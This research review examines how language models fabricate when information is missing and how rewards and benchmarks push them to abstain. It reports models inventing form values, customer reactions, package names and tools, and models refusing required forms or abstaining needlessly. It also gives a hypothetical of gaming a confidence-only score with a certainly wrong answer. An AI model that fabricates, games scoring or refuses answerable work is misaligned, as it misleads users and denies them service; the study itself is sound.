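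Search engines tend to return loosely related pages when nothing matches exactly, so instead of an empty result, the model gets passages with too little information to answer the question.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps searching until it has enough passages to answer the question. This should help when the answer is somewhere in the collection. It is less useful for showing that something doesn't exist, because repeated searches of one collection aren't independent.

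### Forms that require an answer

Companies often have models reply by filling in a form with named fields, so that other software can read the result. Suppose a model has to describe a customer's phone call from a support ticket. The ticket shows a high priority and three earlier contacts, but nobody transcribed the call. The form has three required fields:

| Field | What the form accepts | An honest entry |
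|---|---|---|
| Customer's mood | "Calm", "frustrated" or "angry" | None |
| Main complaints | A list with at least one item | "No complaints recorded", as an item |
| Typical quote | Any text | "No quote available" |

Some systems make a model's output fit a form by blocking every token the form doesn't allow and rescaling the remaining probabilities. If a model would give "unknown" a probability of 90%, "frustrated" 6%, "angry" 3% and "calm" 1%, but the form doesn't allow "unknown", the other three rise to 60%, 30% and 10%. The completed form will probably read "frustrated", and it won't show that "unknown" was the most likely answer before blocking.

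In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models 20 tickets like this one. GPT-5.5 invented a mood for all 20, complaints for 3 and quotes for none. When the form also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, it invented nothing. The prompt only requested that the form be filled in, so GPT-5.5 could have declined. The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly.

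Usman also asked 13 models how people had reacted to social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves. These are the percentages of responses with invented reactions, for six of the models:

| Model | Ordinary prose | Form that allows "insufficient evidence" | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
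| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that a format can cause fabrication, because it almost always abstained when the format allowed it. Opus and Haiku kept their rates low on the last form mainly by refusing to follow it, which would break any software that expects a completed form. The nine open-weight models already invented reactions in 65% to 100% of their prose replies, so the form could not make them much worse. Allowing an empty value didn't fix this. When Usman enforced a form that included "insufficient evidence", five of these models never chose that option for the overall mood.

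Some of the errors are debatable. Thousands of likes are weak evidence that people approved of a post, so "positive" may be a fair guess. But the likes can't support the themes that GPT-5.5 attributed to replies it had never seen.

Instructions can also require a model to invent a value. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract information from images, uses a prompt that tells them what to enter when a required value is missing. They must enter a placeholder such as "#" in text fields without a default, but choose the first option on the list in fields with fixed options. A reader could recognise "#" as a missing value but would have no reason to doubt the first option.

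In two 2026 benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench*, an empty value can be a correct answer. One distinguishes a field that the model explicitly marks as empty from one that it leaves out of its reply, and counts omissions and fabrications separately. The other, by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, treats a left-out field as marked empty and gives credit if the document has no value for it. They describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms.

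### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers build software from packages, which are code that others have published in public registries. A model writing code may tell the programmer to install a package that doesn't exist. In the first large study of this problem, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the packages named by the study's commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for its open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the study's overall figure as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

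Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, no longer lagged far behind, at 4.8%. The commercial models may not have improved, because Churilov counted more strictly than Spracklen and colleagues. An earlier version of Churilov's study used their package lists and found a range of 4.6% to 6.1%.

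These errors are a security risk because anyone can register an unused name. An attacker could publish harmful code under a name that models often invent, and a programmer who followed a model's advice would install it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one package could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within roughly six months, at least one of them with harmful code. Researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so a registration doesn't prove an attack.

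### Tools, files and buttons that aren't there

Agents may also try to use things that are missing from their surroundings. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests that each need a particular tool, such as "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?", and then withheld that tool. The model had either no tools or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. This table gives the percentage of replies that invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one:

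| Model | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| After training to use tools without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| After training to reason and then use tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8 | 50.7 |

An irrelevant tool made abstention less likely, much as insufficient passages did for Gemma. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase after training to reasoning. But the model trained to reason also improved more on the training task, so it may have changed more in other ways. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B had a much smaller effect.

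A model can also pass a test of this kind without being honest. *When2Call* (2025) points out that earlier tests recorded only whether a model called a tool, not what it did instead. A model that made up the time in Park Forest Village without calling a tool would have passed.

Sometimes the right tool is available under an unfamiliar name. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replaced tools with equivalents that had different names. Llama 3.1 8B then chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in 50.4% of cases, up from 22.8%, and Qwen 3.5 9B in 47.6%, up from 19.4%. When given no list of tools, models still tended to name the same tool repeatedly for a given request. They made more errors when this tendency was stronger and conflicted with the list.

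For coding agents, the missing item is usually a file or a piece of code. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs and found that 43.9% included at least one action that assumed something untrue about the agent's surroundings. About 8% of all actions were of this kind, and more than 85% of those involved files, folders, code modules or the names defined in them. Not every failed attempt to open a file reflects a false belief, since trying to open it can be a sensible way to check whether it exists. When agents did recover, they typically needed three more steps. In 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never successfully retried the action.

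*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses live websites. The agent's prompt listed every available action at each step, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box or a "Find" button that fitted its plan but wasn't on the page. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, so the rate is weak evidence about the best agents of 2026.

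A probe could predict these errors from the model's activations before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering the activations corrected 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Steering was much less effective when Aghzal and colleagues changed the layout of the list. The signal the probe had learned for a missing button was therefore partly specific to the layout.

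### Which absences a program can check

A program can often detect a missing package, file, tool or button before the agent acts, because it can check a complete list of what exists. If something isn't on the list, the program can conclude that it doesn't exist. Shan and colleagues' checker looks up the files and code that an action needs, and lets the action through if it can't tell whether they exist. It takes about 1.5 milliseconds. About 94% of its warnings were correct, and its F1 of 81.7% implies that it caught roughly 72% of the bad actions.

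The list of packages has to be current, and the program has to look up the right name. Churilov's earlier lists dated from 2025, so they lacked some packages that existed by the time the models named them. Other names seemed invented but were correct, because code can be loaded under a different name from its package. Programmers install "PyYAML", for example, but load it as "yaml". Correcting these and similar mistakes lowered the estimated rates by about a fifth.

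A package name can be in the registry and still be the wrong one. Raj and Sahu (2026) report in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the suspicious packages their system flagged were already in the registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A simple existence check would have passed them, and it would also pass any invented name that an attacker had since registered.

Checks on tools have the same weakness. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke errors. The models invented 34 tool names when writing requests freely, but only 3 through an interface meant to restrict them to the listed tools. The interface helps because it blocks names that don't exist, whereas Usman's required fields caused trouble because they left no way to give a truthful answer. But neither the interface nor a later check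 shows whether a valid request uses the tool the user needs. In a separate test, Iyer wrote 400 faulty requests that gave one tool the inputs meant for another, and 61 passed the check because the inputs happened to fit both.

When a model extracts data from a typed document, a program can check a quote or number by searching the text for it, but it can't check a customer's mood that way. Scanned forms are even harder to check because a mark may fall between two boxes. Zhang and colleagues had people check every field on their scanned forms, including the blank fields.

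Deciding whether a set of passages contains an answer also takes judgment. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with Joren and colleagues' labels on 93% of the 115 questions, so a model can do this check fairly well, but without the certainty of a lookup. No comparable list exists for most things people ask about, such as festivals, diseases and old local strikes, so a program usually can't determine whether they exist.

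## Training and scoring models to admit what they do not know

When no program can check whether something exists, the model has to decide whether to answer. Developers can train a model to abstain more often, but this helps only if the extra abstentions are mainly on questions it would have got wrong. A model that abstained at random would withhold the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones.

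### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to stop soon after noticing that a question lacked information. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, a model attempts each question several times and a formula gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Their formula is

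reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × wasted share

Correctness is 1 for a right answer or a right abstention, and 0 otherwise. The wasted share is the fraction of the reasoning that comes after the first sentence that mentions missing information. A second language model identifies that sentence.

Suppose a problem about sprints doesn't give their length, and a model points this out in its fifth sentence. If it writes 20 sentences and then abstains, the wasted share is 15/20 and the reward is 0.625. If it abstains after six sentences, the reward is about 0.92. If it writes 20 sentences and makes up a length, the reward is 0.125.

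About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. They came from AbstentionBench and a set of school arithmetic problems, and the test used other questions from the same sources. The average gain in abstention is given as 14.7% in the paper's abstract but 17.5 percentage points in the results section, perhaps because the second average also covers two simpler rewards. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, much less than abstention rose. The main results don't show how much of that drop came from needless abstentions.

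This table compares the three rewards:

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable | Reasoning tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Correctness only | −2 points | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correctness and a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 | 275 |
| Correctness and a penalty for the wasted share | −3 points | 591 | 689 |

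Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the untrained models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. They suggest that the rest, such as repeated attempts at a solution, may lead models to answer anyway. But rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention, even though it barely shortened the reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from including unanswerable questions and giving credit for abstaining on them. The prompt always warned that information might be missing, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

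### Setting the reward for "I don't know"

Rewards are harder to design for factual questions, because whether a model should abstain depends on what it has learned. One common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right, however hard the questions are. It proposes an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts that are correct. At p = 20%, answering earns −0.6 on average, while abstaining earns 0.6 instead of 0.

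*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that search for information. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 1 − p, with p measured before this stage of training. Under both adjustable rewards, answering and abstaining still have the same expected reward at 50%, so the adjustments strengthen the incentive on either side of that threshold without moving it. *To Answer or to Abstain* also subtracts a penalty from the abstention reward, which does move the threshold, and adjusts the penalty during training if the model abstains too much or too little. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 40%.

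*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" while training two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, leaving 48.7% right. If the model had previously answered every question, 67.5% of its answers had been right, so its right answers fell by about 19 percentage points while its wrong ones fell by 22.

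Random abstention at the same rate would have left 39.8% right and 19.2% wrong. Qwen therefore did better than chance at selecting which questions to skip, although nearly half of its abstentions replaced right answers. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice tests.

Granite-3.3-2B was much worse at choosing when to abstain. When its abstention rate rose from zero to 7.0%, its right answers fell from 49.1% to 46.4% and its wrong answers from 50.8% to 46.4%. This was little better than abstaining at random. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it abstained on every question. The same training did not reduce fabrication on open-ended questions, because the models wrote "I don't know" too rarely for the training to reinforce it.

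### Training that ends in constant abstention

Granite's result is an extreme case of a problem other researchers have encountered. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, while the fixed scheme of 1, 0 and −1 led to what it calls abstention collapse.

Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, gets it wrong seven times and abstains once. The abstention has the highest reward of the eight, so training makes abstaining more likely. If the model later abstains in all eight attempts, each earns 0, so none is above average. The model then stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned to answer it.

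A scoring rule can favour the right behaviour in principle but still produce a model that stops trying to answer when a developer trains on it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically and presents the result as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proposes a remedy that resembles 2025 work by Damani and colleagues. Their model states its confidence with its answer, and the reward combines correctness with a penalty called the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result. A model that is 70% confident loses 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. Over many questions, it loses least by reporting its true chance of being right. *Abstention as an Action* argues that correctness must carry more weight than the confidence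 score. If only the confidence score counted, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

### Knowledge tests that penalise errors

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, recorded wrong answers and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by an index that penalizes wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, from law to software engineering, and models answer them without web search. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and an abstention counts as zero. Under the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues describe, guessing therefore improves the expected score only when a model is more than 50% confident.

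Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, published the first results in November 2025. Even the leading models scored only slightly above zero. xAI's Grok 4 gave the most right answers, but Anthropic led the index because its models gave fewer wrong ones.

In October 2026, the company replaced the test with a version without the questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads that autumn's scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2.

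Fable 5.1 must therefore have answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the missing figures follow from its "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. If r is the share it got right, then

r − 0.11 × (1 − r) = 0.54

and r is about 0.59. The rounded results are:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Index |
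|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1's share of right answers was about 9 points higher than Carbon's, but its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. Fable 5.1 would rank higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. Users might prefer Fable 5.1 if they can easily check answers, and Carbon otherwise.

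A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining too readily. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the index. It must therefore have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and did not fully answer at least about half. The scores don't show how many of those it could have answered correctly.

Guessing now also affects a more general ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Raschka, an AI researcher who tracks the index, reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of it and avoiding hallucination another 5%. If the index uses the percentages directly, Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4 points from the two parts and Carbon about 10.3. This is a step towards the change in mainstream tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

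### What developers report

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, or 57 on the index's usual scale. That score isn't comparable with Fable 5.1's 46, because the card came out on 1 September, before Artificial Analysis removed the easier questions.

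The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. The two models' net scores were close enough that the difference could be noise. In about 4,100 automated investigations of each model, Anthropic also tested for false statements about material in the model's context. Mythos 5.1 made up or misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less often than previous models. A developer can therefore reduce one kind of fabrication without reducing another.

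In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a similar tradeoff. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but fabricated facts slightly more often.

According to Aigazine's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, a grading model with web access checked replies to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims, down from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of replies with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI as saying that the later GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. All these models predate GPT-6.

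OpenAI's error rates look far lower than Fable 5.1's 22% mainly because the tests differ. AA-Omniscience consists of difficult questions, while most claims in everyday conversation are easy to get right. The OpenAI figures also cover false claims but not needless abstentions. A model could improve on this measure by learning more, by hedging or by leaving out whatever it was unsure of, and these changes would affect users very differently.

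The independent test also compares Google's models over time. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%. This means that when the model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 91% of the time, not that 91% of all its answers were wrong. The rates of 11% and 4% for the two Gemini 4 models come from a revised set of questions, but the revision is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The scores don't show what Google changed, or whether the new models are better at judging their own knowledge or just more cautious.

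### Would better incentives be enough?

Kalai and colleagues think changing how mainstream tests score errors would remove a major reason for models to guess. Their proposal depends on models having some usable indication of when they are likely to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that models often have such an indication but fail to act on it. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Qwen-3-4B's results on the medical questions also fit this view, since rewarding abstention would not have made the model abstain selectively if it had no such indication.

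Other findings suggest that the signal is often too poor. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions it would get wrong, but it still answered most of those where a real association had misled it. Rare facts cause a different problem. If a model can judge only by familiarity, as Jung and Gonen's results suggest, a larger penalty for errors will make it reject more obscure real festivals as well as more imaginary ones.

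Users' preferences may also discourage models from abstaining. Developers already train models to give responses that people like, so if people prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", training will still discourage abstention after the tests change. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so a developer must choose one threshold for users with different needs. A model that leaves more than a third of hard questions without a full answer, as Gemini 4 Carbon does, may suit a doctor but annoy someone preparing a pub quiz.

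One way to tell whether a reward improves a model's judgement or only changes its caution is to train the same model with several different rewards and record how often it gives unsupported answers and how often it abstains needlessly. If every fall in unsupported answers brings a matching rise in needless abstentions, only the model's caution is changing. If one rate falls while the other stays level, the model has become better at telling which questions it can answer. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5, with almost the same net score, which looks like a change in caution. Tsvilodub and colleagues' models seem to have improved their judgement, but on questions that leave out a detail, where the question itself shows that something is missing.
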